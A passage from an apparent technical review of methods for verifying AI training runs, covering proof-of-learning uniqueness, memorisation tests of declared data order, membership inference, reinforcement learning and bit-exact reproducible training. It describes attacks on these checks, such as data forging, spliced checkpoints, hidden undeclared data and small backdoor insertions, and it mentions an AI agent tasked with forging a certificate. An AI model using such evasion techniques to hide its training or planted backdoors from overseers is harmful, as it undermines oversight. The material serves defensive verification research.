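where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Swapping the two units gives 7σ(5x) + 3σ(2x), which is the same for every x. But the list of weights has changed from (2, 5, 3, 7) to (5, 2, 7, 3). The distance between these lists is about 7.1, while the length of each, measured from zero, is 9.3.

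A layer with b hidden units has b! such arrangements, where b! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to b. Three units have 6, ten have about 3.6 million, and thirteen have more than 6 billion. In a network with several hidden layers, the total is the product of the layers' counts.

The second premise is that training preserves these rearrangements. If someone rearranges the hidden units of the initial weights and then trains on the same data in the same order, the final weights match those of the original run, rearranged in the same way. This holds for all common training methods, apart from rounding noise.

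The third is that all arrangements of the random initial weights are equally likely, which is true of the usual ways of drawing them. So training is equally likely to produce any rearrangement of a given end point.

The fourth premise, the only one nobody has proved, is that a huge number of these rearranged end points lie far apart. Suppose K of them are all more than 2r from one another. Then any target is within r of at most one of them, so by symmetry a random start ends within r of the target with probability at most 1/K. The argument requires K to grow faster than any polynomial in the number of weights, which would make the chance of guessing a suitable start negligible.

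In practice, a much smaller K might be enough. The Prover has to complete a training run to find out where a seed leads, so with a K of one million, it would need about a million runs on average to succeed once.

Choi and colleagues give two cases in which the argument fails. One is a linear model, which has no hidden units to rearrange. Its loss has a single lowest point, and training leads close to it from any start, so a Prover could alter the dataset slightly and still arrive at nearly the same model. The other is a network that always ends training with every weight at zero. Rearranging its weights changes nothing, so the supposedly separate end points are all the same.

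Ordinary networks probably lie somewhere between these cases and the ideal. Swapping two hidden units with almost identical weights barely changes the network's weights, so some arrangements will be close together. The argument still holds as long as enough of the other arrangements are far apart. Choi and colleagues leave open which conditions would ensure this, but they point out that anyone with a trained model can rearrange its weights and measure the distances.

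### Evidence from experiments

Fang and colleagues trained the same network on the same data several times, changing only the random initial weights and the random choice of batches, and measured how far apart the final weights were. For ResNet-20, the final weights of different runs were 71.5 apart on average, and each run's weights were 55.5 from zero. For ResNet-50, these distances were 58.1 and 44.6. Two sets of weights at right angles, each 55.5 from zero, would be 78.5 apart, so the ResNet-20 runs ended with nearly unrelated weights.

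These distances were far larger than the errors from honestly repeating short stretches of a run. They support uniqueness by showing that, at least for two fairly small image classifiers, a run from another seed does not reach the same weights by accident. They don't show what a forger could achieve by aiming for those weights.

Fang and colleagues therefore also tried to steer a model towards a known target from a different starting point. They applied the update from each training example in turn and measured whether it moved the model closer. None did, either at the start of training or after 200 passes through the data. The update from a batch is the average of the updates from its examples, so reordering the data looked unlikely to help. They then tried to construct artificial data, but reducing the training loss often conflicted with approaching the target. They concluded that methods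 of this kind that need little computation probably do not exist yet, but acknowledged that experiments cannot cover every attack.

The forger in these experiments is weaker than the one a regulator would face. It had the final weights but not the original transcript, so it had to find a complete training path from a new starting point. A developer hiding its own violation has every true checkpoint. It could keep them all and replace only the forbidden batches with innocent ones that produce nearly the same updates, a technique called data forging. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing forgeries can be detected because their errors are well above normal reproduction noise, but whether exact forgery is feasible remains open. The hash-derived seed gives some further protection because replacing any of the data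 changes the starting point and data order that the Verifier expects.

### Why a proof is difficult

Fang and colleagues explain why it is hard to replace experiments with a formal guarantee. A neural network's loss, unlike a linear model's, has many low points, and many valid training routes lead to each. A guarantee would require knowing whether someone who already has one of these low points can construct a valid route to it with less computation than training requires, which is an open problem in learning theory.

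They proved that a computationally efficient forging method would need certain properties. For example, it would tend to produce a narrower range of transcripts than honest training, which the Verifier might be able to test for. But they could not show whether any method has all the necessary properties.

Solving this problem would still not be enough for Shavit's framework. Fang and colleagues ask only whether forgery can take less compute than training, and a Prover hiding a violation might be willing to use more compute than training requires.

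Baker and colleagues suggest a way to narrow this gap. If the Verifier can account for how the Prover uses nearly all its chips, the Prover can secretly use at most about as much computing on a forgery as the declared run should have taken. This is closer to the problem that Jia and colleagues set out to solve. It makes uniqueness easier to defend, but only if the Verifier can also find hidden data centres and detect inflated claims about how much computing a declared task used.

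### How the assumption reached policy reports

Policy researchers have since built on this work, some stating its assumptions more clearly than others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends partial re-running to let states show that they are not using their chips for a forbidden run. A trusted data centre would repeat parts of a declared task and confirm that the results match and, "therefore, that the declared workload was actually how some compute was used".

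That inference requires that only one training history could have produced the snapshot, which the main text doesn't mention. Scher and Thiergart say in the executive summary that the obstacle to re-running is the need for a data centre that both sides trust.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge the problem in an appendix table of mechanisms. In the entry for Proof-of-Training-Transcript, they write that it may be "impossible to know" that a given transcript is the only feasible one. They rate the mechanism's feasibility as medium and expect it to take one to three years to develop. The chapter on training runs reproduces 11 of the table's 34 rows on the subject, but not this one. They also advise most readers to read only the executive summary, so few are likely to see the warning.

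Baker and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND in 2025, separate the two claims. "Faithfulness" means that running the declared task produces the declared results, which the Verifier can test by re-running samples. "Uniqueness" means that nobody could in practice produce such a declaration without having run the task. To establish uniqueness, the Verifier needs additional constraints, and Baker and colleagues list more than a dozen candidates. These include a verifiably random starting point and data order, a limit on the computing power available for forgery, and a check that the model improves during training at the rate expected from earlier models.

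Baker and colleagues also consider a form of cheating that Choi and colleagues do not explicitly address. A Prover could submit "training" code that ignores the gradients and overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data. Each re-run would then reproduce the declared checkpoints without any real training. Baker and colleagues would require the code to follow the structure of gradient descent, changing the weights only by adding a simple function of the gradients. The Verifier could recompute those gradients with its own code.

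They write that it is unclear which constraints would be enough, that the methods rest on rules of thumb, and that new attacks may appear. Most of these caveats are in an appendix too, but their summary lists detecting such forgeries as an open challenge, which Scher and Thiergart's summary does not.

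## Using a model's memory of recent data to check what it was trained on

Deriving the order of the training data from a hash makes a false history harder to construct, but only if the Verifier can confirm that the Prover followed that order. Re-running training could confirm it for a few segments, but would take a lot of compute. The third proposal, by Choi and colleagues, is a test that takes little enough compute to apply to every segment. It relies on local memorisation, a model's tendency to temporarily fit the data it has just been trained on better than other data.

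Models are known to fit their training data better than unseen data. This check depends on the more specific claim that the advantage peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the data, and then fades. If this holds for every honest run, each checkpoint contains a rough record of the data used just before it. If some kinds of training don't produce this pattern, the Verifier loses its only check that covers the whole run, and may suspect honest developers whose checkpoints lack it.

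### Measuring memorisation

The Verifier needs some data that the model has never trained on. The Prover holds out the last part of the hash-derived order as a validation set, so it cannot pick convenient examples. If L(d, W) is the loss of a model with weights W on a data point d, the memorisation score is

M(d, W) = (mean loss on the validation set) − L(d, W).

A positive score means that the model predicts d better than it predicts unseen data on average. Some documents are simply easier to predict than others, so the jump in the score from one checkpoint to the next is more informative:

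ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

where Wᵢ now stands for the i-th checkpoint. Suppose that during one segment the mean validation loss falls from 3.30 to 3.25, while the loss on a document in that segment falls from 3.40 to 3.15. The document's score rises from −0.10 to 0.10, a jump of 0.20. The other 0.05 of its improvement is general progress, which the formula removes.

In the GPT-2 run described earlier, the average score for each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. Most individual data points also showed the effect, so the Verifier can look for it in a small random sample. The effect was only marginal at the first checkpoint. The pattern disappeared when Choi and colleagues compared the checkpoints with a different random order of the same data, but it persisted when they trained a model on the same data twice.

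### Testing the declared order

To test whether a checkpoint matches its declared segment, the Verifier estimates the median jump at that checkpoint for points drawn from the whole training set. It then draws points from the declared segment and counts how many have jumps above that median. If the declared order is false, the segment is a random sample of the training set, so about half of its points should have jumps above the median.

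The count then behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With 100 points, the Verifier expects about 50 above the median, and the probability of 65 or more is about 0.2 percent. A count of 60 would be weaker evidence, since the probability of 60 or more is about 3 percent. But the Verifier can combine the segments. If all 18 segments of the GPT-2 run gave 60 out of 100, the probability of a total at least that high by chance would be below one in a quadrillion.

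Passing this test shows that the declared order left a trace in the checkpoints, but the Prover may still have trained on only part of the declared data. Suppose that 80 percent of the points a model has just trained on exceed the median. If the Prover trained on only half of a segment, the expected share would be 65 percent, the average of 80 percent for the half it used and 50 percent for the half it skipped, and the segment would probably pass.

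### Bounding the share of skipped data

The Verifier uses a second calculation to estimate how much of a segment the Prover could have left out. A Prover might skip data to save money, or to make room for undeclared data without lengthening the segment. The Verifier picks a cut-off so that, say, 10 percent of the validation points have jumps below it. Points that the model trained on should rarely have such small jumps.

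Let κ be the share of the segment that the Prover skipped. If the skipped points behave like validation points, the share of the whole segment that falls below the cut-off is

s = κ · s_unseen + (1 − κ) · s_trained

where s_unseen is the share for validation points and s_trained the share for points that the model did train on. The Verifier can measure s and s_unseen. It cannot measure s_trained separately because it does not know which points the Prover skipped. But the last term cannot be negative, so dropping it gives an upper bound:

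κ ≤ s / s_unseen.

Suppose that 1 percent of trained points and 10 percent of unseen points fall below the cut-off. A Prover that skips half the segment produces s = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%, and the bound is 5.5/10, or 55 percent. A Prover that trains on the whole segment produces s = 1% and a bound of 10 percent. Skipping 5 percent of the data gives a bound of 14.5 percent, only slightly higher than the bound for skipping nothing.

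Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 segments with 0, 5, 50 or 95 percent of the data left out. They sampled 1 percent of the points and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. The bound was close to the share actually left out and consistently separated honest segments from those with even small omissions. The Verifier would re-run any segment with a high bound, because a high bound does not prove that the Prover skipped data.

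The derivation, in an appendix, assumes that the Prover skips points at random. A dishonest Prover could instead choose, for example, documents that nearly duplicate others in the segment, because the model's loss on them would fall anyway. If only 2 percent of these documents fell below the cut-off, a Prover that skipped half the segment would have s = 1.5%, and the Verifier would calculate a bound of 15 percent. The experiments on skipped data used random omissions, so they do not show how well the test works against a Prover that selects carefully.

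### What the tests cost and which forgeries they catch

For each segment, the Verifier calculates losses for a 1 percent sample of the declared data at two checkpoints, and for two comparison samples of the same size. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same data, so the total is about 1.3 percent of the computation used for training (4 × 1% ÷ 3). Re-running suspicious segments takes additional computation.

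Because the Verifier can test every checkpoint, the Prover can no longer rely on random re-runs missing a few falsified ones. One such forgery joins the beginning of one training run to the end of another, to hide what happened earlier in the second run. At the join, the model's memory of data from the first run disappears abruptly instead of fading slowly as usual. A Prover could also invent intermediate checkpoints by blending two sets of weights in gradually changing proportions. In a simulation of this attack, the validation loss looked normal, but the blended checkpoints did not show the expected peaks in memorisation.

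Undeclared data is much harder to detect, because the Verifier can only compute losses on data it has. Choi and colleagues added 50 percent more text from the same source to one segment and found that the memorisation test results looked the same. The extra text moved the weights further than usual during that segment, and so did adding just 5 percent more data in the form of code from GitHub. The Verifier could notice the unusual distance and re-run the segment. If the Prover removed an equal amount of declared data to keep the distance normal, the skipped-data test might reveal the removal.

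These indirect signs fail when the addition is small. Choi and colleagues write that their method cannot detect modest additions to a few segments, so it cannot find copyright violations or the few examples needed to plant a backdoor. A Prover might also hide a larger addition by secretly lowering the learning rate, which makes the weights change less. Choi and colleagues leave that attack to future work.

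Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose a different approach because a valid pattern of memorisation does not rule out additional undeclared data. In their system, software records a compact fingerprint of the weights after every update, and randomly chosen updates are replayed to check them against the declared data. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For a model with about 2 billion weights, training took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory. Their practical version depends on a different assumption, that the trainer cannot forge or modify the disguised program that signs the records.

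### Evidence from larger models

Choi and colleagues also tested three models from Pythia, a family whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The models had 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models, and a sample of 0.1 percent of the data was sometimes enough to see it. It weakened late in training, when developers usually lower the learning rate. Near the end of training, the jumps for recent and older data overlapped heavily in the smallest model, but the effect was still clear in the largest.

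Research on the limits of memorisation gives some reason to doubt that this trend continues. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on random strings, which a model can learn only by storing them, and found that the models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per weight, so the limit depends on the network and the task. Even at 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens could store only about 0.002 bits per token if it divided its capacity equally among them.

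Morris and colleagues then measured how this affects membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data. The usual method judges that an item was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. They scored this method on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the score was 0.96 after training on 19 million text sequences and 0.55 after training on 171 million. They predict that the method will do no better than guessing on the average item for modern language models, which train on at least 100 tokens per weight.

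This prediction concerns finished models and judgements about one data point at a time. A Verifier with a training transcript has an easier task because it can test a checkpoint saved soon after the model was trained on the data and combine evidence from thousands of data points.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed how much it helps to combine evidence from many training examples. Its test is meant to let a developer prove that someone else's model derives from its own. The test takes a large sample of the original training data and correlates each example's position in the training order with the probability that the suspect model gives it. If the suspect model derives from the developer's, later examples should be slightly more probable.

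The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. But if the developer shuffled its data and the suspect model is unrelated, the true correlation is zero, and chance correlations over a million examples are usually around 0.001. A measured correlation of 0.01 would be ten times that, and the probability of getting one that large by chance is below one in 10²⁰. With only a thousand examples, chance correlations are around 0.03, so a correlation of 0.01 would be indistinguishable from chance.

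Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of the result arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. For one model with 7 billion weights, they could still detect the order of the first pass through the data after training on another 544 billion tokens. They also found strong evidence that a widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights had trained on a different version of its dataset from the one in its documentation. Finding such a mismatch is close to what a Verifier would need to do, although the developers had no apparent reason to hide the truth.

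*Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a language model fine-tuned on six datasets in turn had a direction in its internal activity along which the datasets were ordered by how recently the model had trained on them. This ordering remained after thirty more passes over all six datasets mixed together. It may help a Verifier establish the order of training, but it also shows that a model's record of its data can be more complicated than a peak followed by steady fading.

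The results at larger scale support the data-order test more than the skipped-data bound. The test can confirm an order from a very weak trace if the sample is large, but the bound requires trained and unseen points to look clearly different. For example, if 8 percent of trained points and 10 percent of unseen points fell below the cut-off, the bound for an honest segment would show only that at most 80 percent of its data was skipped. A larger sample would measure that figure more precisely but would not lower it.

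### Membership inference as proof

Authors and publishers often want to prove that a company trained a model on their work, but they have no training transcript or checkpoints. Several researchers have proposed using membership inference instead. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, object that nobody can bound the method's false-positive rate, the chance that a work is flagged when the developer did not use it.

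To calculate this rate, the accuser would have to know how the same model would behave if it had been trained without the work. That requires training the model again, probably many times, on a dataset the accuser has never seen. Researchers have tried three substitutes:

- They compare the work with material published after the model's training data was collected. But newer articles mention newer events and differ in topic and style, so a model may react differently to them even if it saw neither.
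- They use only works published just before and just after that date. This reduces the differences, but it excludes nearly all older works, and the developer may have collected its data from a given website much earlier than the official date.
- They compare the published work with unpublished drafts. But other people quote and discuss a published work, so a model can learn about it without ever training on it.

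Zhang and colleagues illustrate the last problem with an imaginary case in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, so that the books might equally have been about "Leo Osborne". A model trained only on Wikipedia would assign a higher probability to the version with "Harry Potter", because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. Someone who tested the model by comparing the two versions would wrongly conclude that it had trained on the books.

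To make it possible to test whether a model trained on a work, the owner can insert a canary, a meaningless random string, before publishing it. Suppose a newspaper hides a random nine-digit number in the code of a web page. The newspaper later computes the model's loss on all one billion possible numbers and finds the real one among the 1,000 with the lowest loss. If the model had not trained on the page, the chance of this would be at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. In general, the false-positive rate is at most k/N when the real string ranks among the best k of N equally likely ones. The calculation holds only if the owner chose the string at random and nobody copied it elsewhere.

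Owners can also watermark a text by using a secret random key to slightly favour certain words. A model trained on the text picks up this preference, which a statistical test can detect even when only 5 percent of the training text is watermarked. The third option is to make the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

The hash-derived order gives the Verifier an advantage similar to a canary's. The order assigns each document to a segment at random, so the Verifier can calculate how likely a false order is to pass the data-order test by luck. An outsider with only the finished model has no such random assignment to use.

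All three kinds of accepted evidence show that a model trained on particular data. Many rules would instead require a developer to show that it did not use certain data, such as instructions for making weapons. A regulator could place canaries in restricted datasets, but finding no trace of them in the model would prove little, because the developer might have removed them before training.

### Reinforcement learning

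The protocol of Choi and colleagues does not cover reinforcement learning, which has become much more important since 2023. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. This suggests that a check limited to pretraining would miss a growing part of how models get their abilities, although one supplier's work isn't enough to determine what share of their computing power developers use for reinforcement learning.

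The memorisation test may not work for reinforcement learning, which also lacks a dataset to hash in advance. In pretraining, the loss on a fixed text falls because each update makes the model better at predicting that text. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, so there may be no fixed text whose loss should fall.

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion weights. They trained it on 64 mathematics questions, mixed with others, and held out 64 similar questions. They then tried to tell the two sets apart using the model's loss on the written solutions. They scored this test by the probability that it ranks a random trained question above a random untrained one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.66 after one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on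 the solutions and 0.91 after two. After reinforcement learning with the same exposure to the questions, it was 0.49.

The reinforcement learning raised the model's loss on the written solutions by the same amount for both sets of questions. After training, its rate of correct answers was about 8 percentage points higher on the trained questions than on the others, compared with 1 point before. With so few questions, the true gap after training could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points.

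This suggests testing for changes in the model's behaviour instead. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how reinforcement learning changed models with 3 and 7 billion weights. For each question, they compared the share of correct answers and the probabilities the model gave to its answers before and after training. Their method scored between 0.71 and 0.84 on the same scale, while tests based mainly on loss scored between 0.50 and 0.65. A Verifier with the Prover's checkpoints could easily make this comparison.

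The method is still too weak to prove that a model was trained on a particular question. When Liu and colleagues allowed only one false alarm per thousand untrained questions, the method found between 7 and 15 percent of the trained ones. It did little better than guessing on questions the model could already answer reliably. Those questions matter less, because when every attempt gets the same score, the training update is close to zero. The method also produced false alarms on easy untrained questions, because training on other questions had improved the model's answers to them.

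Reinforcement learning can also affect what a model reveals about earlier training. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the large model DeepSeek-V3.1 on harmless facts that contained no personal information. The rate at which it exactly reproduced email addresses it had memorised earlier rose from 15.5 to 37 percent. A Verifier that tested only the finished model could therefore mistake an effect of later training for evidence about the original data. The Verifier should test pretraining data on checkpoints saved during pretraining.

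For reinforcement learning, the Prover could log every attempt and its score. The Verifier could then check whether the next checkpoint gave higher probability to the successful attempts and lower probability to the failed ones. Dai et al. and Liu et al. got poor results with loss, but they scored written solutions or newly generated answers rather than logged attempts, so their results do not rule this out. However, the log would come from the Prover's own model, and hashing it would not stop the Prover from selecting convenient attempts. The Verifier would still have to re-run some of the logged steps, including the generation of the attempts, and small differences between machines can change which words a model generates.

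## Making training repeatable to the last bit

If a check re-runs training and tolerates small differences between machines, attackers can hide false steps within that tolerance. The fourth proposal removes the differences. If an honest repeat always gives exactly the same weights, the Verifier can reject any mismatch without having to estimate how much honest runs can differ. It can also compare short hashes instead of whole checkpoints.

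Whether two training runs match exactly depends on how computers do arithmetic, which engineers can control, and not on how neural networks learn. By 2026 several teams had reproduced real training runs exactly, with very different amounts of overhead.

### Why honest repeats drift apart

Computers store most of the numbers used in training in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵ it can represent only even numbers. If a computer adds 1 to 2²⁴, the exact result lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it back to 2²⁴. Adding another 1 also changes nothing. But if the computer first adds the two 1s together and then adds 2 to 2²⁴, it gets 2²⁴ + 2.

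Training consists largely of long sums, which a GPU splits among thousands of parallel threads. GPU models differ in memory and number of computing units, so they split the same sum differently. Even a single GPU can give different results between runs if its threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, identifies these "atomic" additions as a frequent cause of differences between training runs.

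Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list other causes that they had to eliminate:

- Many chips can calculate a × b + c in one fused operation, which rounds once, or as a multiplication followed by an addition, which rounds twice. In three-digit decimal arithmetic, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 if the operation is fused, but 0 if the computer first rounds the product to 1.02. Software that translates the program for each chip decides which version to use.
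- Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while ordinary processors and Nvidia's GPUs keep them by default.
- Different platforms draw different random numbers from the same seed.
- When many chips train one model, they add up their gradients over a network, in an order that depends on the number of chips and on the method that the communication software selects. Repeating such a sum on one machine gave the same answer to about one part in 100 billion, but not exactly.

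These discrepancies are tiny, but they grow because each training step starts from the result of the previous one. As a result, an honest repeat of Jia and colleagues' full ResNet-20 run ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Rounding also affects how finished models perform. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU generation.

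### Repeating on the same machine and on different machines

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. Bitwise reproducibility is a stronger property that also requires the same result on different hardware. PyTorch, a widely used program for training neural networks, has a deterministic mode, but according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, its guarantee covers only one release on one platform.

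In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same networks on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. Each type of GPU could repeat its own results exactly, but the three types produced three different models.

A developer that writes its own low-level software can achieve determinism on matching machines with little loss of speed. DeepSeek built deterministic routines for every stage of training and running its V4 model, and reports "minimal performance overhead". It built them to find bugs and keep the model's behaviour consistent, not for verification.

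*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that even standard software usually gives identical results when running a finished model, which is simpler than training one. The runs being compared used the same model of chip, software versions and number format, and the same number of chips shared each calculation. A Verifier that can match the Prover's equipment therefore has a much easier task than one that must use different chips.

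### Three routes to an exact match

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the Prover calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after every layer. Differences between machines start in the extra digits, so rounding usually removes them. It fails when the two machines' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3. The Prover therefore logs which way it rounded whenever a result is close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

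With this log, the auditor reproduced the Prover's weights exactly for every pairing of the three GPU types, in both ResNet-50 training and GPT-2 fine-tuning. Training took the Prover 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log for ResNet-50 was 96 megabytes per step, or about 7.5 terabytes for the full run, although the auditor needed only about 25 of the logged decisions at each step.

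The log also lets a dishonest Prover choose among up to 2ⁿ final models that the auditor would accept, where n is the number of decisions close enough to go either way. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the Prover could not use this freedom to plant a backdoor of its choice, because all of these models still come from the agreed data and settings, but they call for more study of what such a Prover could do.

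In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) objected that the errors aren't guaranteed to stay within the extra digits. They instead fixed the order of the additions, which removes the need for a log. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a separate sum, so their software library, RepOps, can compute many entries at once while adding the terms of each entry in the same order on every chip. The chip loses the speed it would gain by splitting a sum into parts. In tests with 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time, training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67 percent longer on an Nvidia A100 and 374 percent longer on the smaller T4.

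Disputes also take little computation to settle when results are exact. Suppose two parties train the same model for 8,000 steps, save a checkpoint every 400 steps, and end with different hashes. A referee compares their checkpoint hashes and finds the first interval in which they diverge. Both parties re-run those 400 steps, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and then re-run the 20 disputed steps, comparing hashes after each one. This finds the first step where they disagree after repeating 420 steps, about 5 percent of the run. Comparing hashes within that step narrows the dispute to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, which the referee can compute itself.

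The referee always identifies the correct result if at least one party is honest. This suits a customer who can hire two competing contractors. A regulator would need a second organisation to repeat the whole run using the Prover's data, without colluding with the Prover.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) shifted the work from the Prover to the Verifier, so the Prover can keep using its fast matrix routines. They systematically tested how Nvidia's matrix-multiplication units round and in what order they add, then wrote software that reproduces the results exactly on an ordinary processor. The software worked for three generations of Nvidia chips and for number formats as small as 8 bits. But training also involves other operations, and ordinary processors multiply matrices far more slowly than GPUs, so this approach is better suited to spot checks than to repeating long stretches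 of training.

### Open-1B

The largest demonstration across different kinds of hardware is Open-1B, a language model that the company Gensyn released in September 2026. Gensyn trained its 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips for about 28 days. Anyone can repeat any of its 80,957 training steps on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and compare the result with a published hash.

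Gensyn extended RepOps, a library its researchers had developed for *Verde*, to remove all the differences listed above. Where chips behave differently, RepOps matches the least capable one. For example, Apple's GPUs turn extremely small numbers into zero, so RepOps does the same on every chip. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result does not depend on how the chips divide the work.

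The training data form a single stream in an order that does not depend on the number of chips. One machine can repeat a step by processing the batches of all 48 chips in turn and adding up the gradients in the order the cluster used. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each of which restarted from an earlier checkpoint. These restarts let Gensyn compare the hashes of repeated steps during training.

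Repeating the entire run is unrealistic for most auditors. At the per-chip speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and nearly two and a half years to repeat the whole run. They propose that many independent auditors check individual steps and together cover the run.

With exact matching, a false step can no longer pass by staying within a tolerance, so auditors catch every false step they check. But Donaghy and colleagues also want to rule out backdoors. Inserting a backdoor may take only a few data points, so auditors would have to check almost every step.

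All this made training much slower. On the 48 chips, an optimised PyTorch version of the model processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second, or about 6.7 times as many when the comparison includes hashing the model's state, which took about 6 seconds per step. On a single machine with eight chips, the ratio without hashing was 6.8. It fell as Gensyn added machines because the slow network between them slowed PyTorch more, so a faster network could widen the gap again.

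On one machine, RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch when both used 16-bit numbers. Gensyn therefore did most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit integers. By the end of training, the losses of the 8-bit and 16-bit versions differed by about 0.2. Open-1B's loss on held-out text fell by the same amount between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens, so using 8-bit integers may have made the model considerably worse.

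Gensyn has a commercial interest in these results. It is building a network that trains models on strangers' computers, and customers will use it only if they can check the work. Gensyn published the data, checkpoints and audit software for Open-1B, so outsiders can test its claims about Open-1B more easily than most companies' claims.

But the RepOps library is proprietary. If it contained an error or a hidden function, the original run and the repeat would both include it, and their hashes would still match. A government would need to inspect the library's source code or write its own equivalent.

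### Replaying on matching machines

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) avoids most of this overhead by having the auditor use the same type of chip and software as the Prover. The Prover here is a contractor that fine-tunes a customer's language model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. As in Proof-of-Learning, the auditor repeats selected stretches of training from checkpoints that the contractor sealed in advance, but in this scheme the results must match exactly. Each checkpoint therefore has to include other data besides the weights, such as the running averages of past gradients and the state of the random number generator.

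All 2,100 replayed training steps, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, matched the originals exactly. A separate 100-step run contained three planted violations: a false loss report, a false report of an update's size and a skipped update. An audit of ten randomly chosen steps rejected the run when it reached the false update size, and checks aimed at the other two violations caught both.

Xia and colleagues also tried to shorten audits by checking more of the steps with unusual losses or update sizes. This cut the typical audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests where the violation was an increased learning rate. It lengthened the audit by 38 percent when the violation was skipped updates, because those steps did not stand out. The researchers set the number of checks using knowledge of where the violations were, which a real auditor would not have.

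Deterministic arithmetic slowed training of the larger models by roughly 9 to 13 percent when texts were 512 tokens long. With texts of 2,048 tokens, the total slowdown was 49.9 percent for a model with 7 billion weights and 78.6 percent for one with 1.5 billion. Open-1B trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, so the lower figures are a poor guide to how much pretraining would slow down. Recording and hashing the steps added less than 1 percent.

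In Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses*, the Prover's own machine replays about 1 percent of the updates during training, so differences between machines never arise. The Verifier checks the resulting certificate without repeating any training. In a test on two GPUs, the system slowed training by at most 19 percent. The GPUs spent much of their time exchanging data, which let the system do its extra copying while they waited. The system can't reliably catch isolated violations, because a single false update has a 99 percent chance of not being replayed.

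The low overhead also depends on trusting the disguised program that signs the certificate. Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent to forge a certificate, and it failed after eight hours of work. They do not claim that the program is completely secure, and a company or state with a serious reason to cheat could spend years trying to forge one. A cryptographic proof could in principle replace the program, but Liu and Sharma chose the program because it is faster.

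### Why the costs differ

| Scheme | Largest model tested | Where the repeat matches exactly | Extra training time for the Prover | What the Verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights | Three types of Nvidia GPU | 20–40% | An auditor with access to the data and enough chips to repeat the run |
| Arun and colleagues | 1 billion (full training) | Different GPUs, one at a time | 67% on an A100, 374% on a T4 | That at least one of the parties training the model is honest |
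| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion | Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | About 420%, or 570% with hashing | The RepOps library, and auditors who together check enough steps |
| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion (fine-tuning only) | The same type of chip and software | 13–50% for 7 billion weights | An auditor with matching chips and access to the data and checkpoints |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | The Prover's own machine | At most 19% | A disguised program on the Prover's machine |

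The spread comes mainly from how different the two machines are allowed to be. Chip makers tune their fastest routines to each chip model, and these routines add numbers in whatever order suits that chip. Open-1B's software can't use these routines where another supported machine couldn't reproduce their results. A scheme that replays training on matching chips only needs each routine to give the same result every time it runs on the same inputs.

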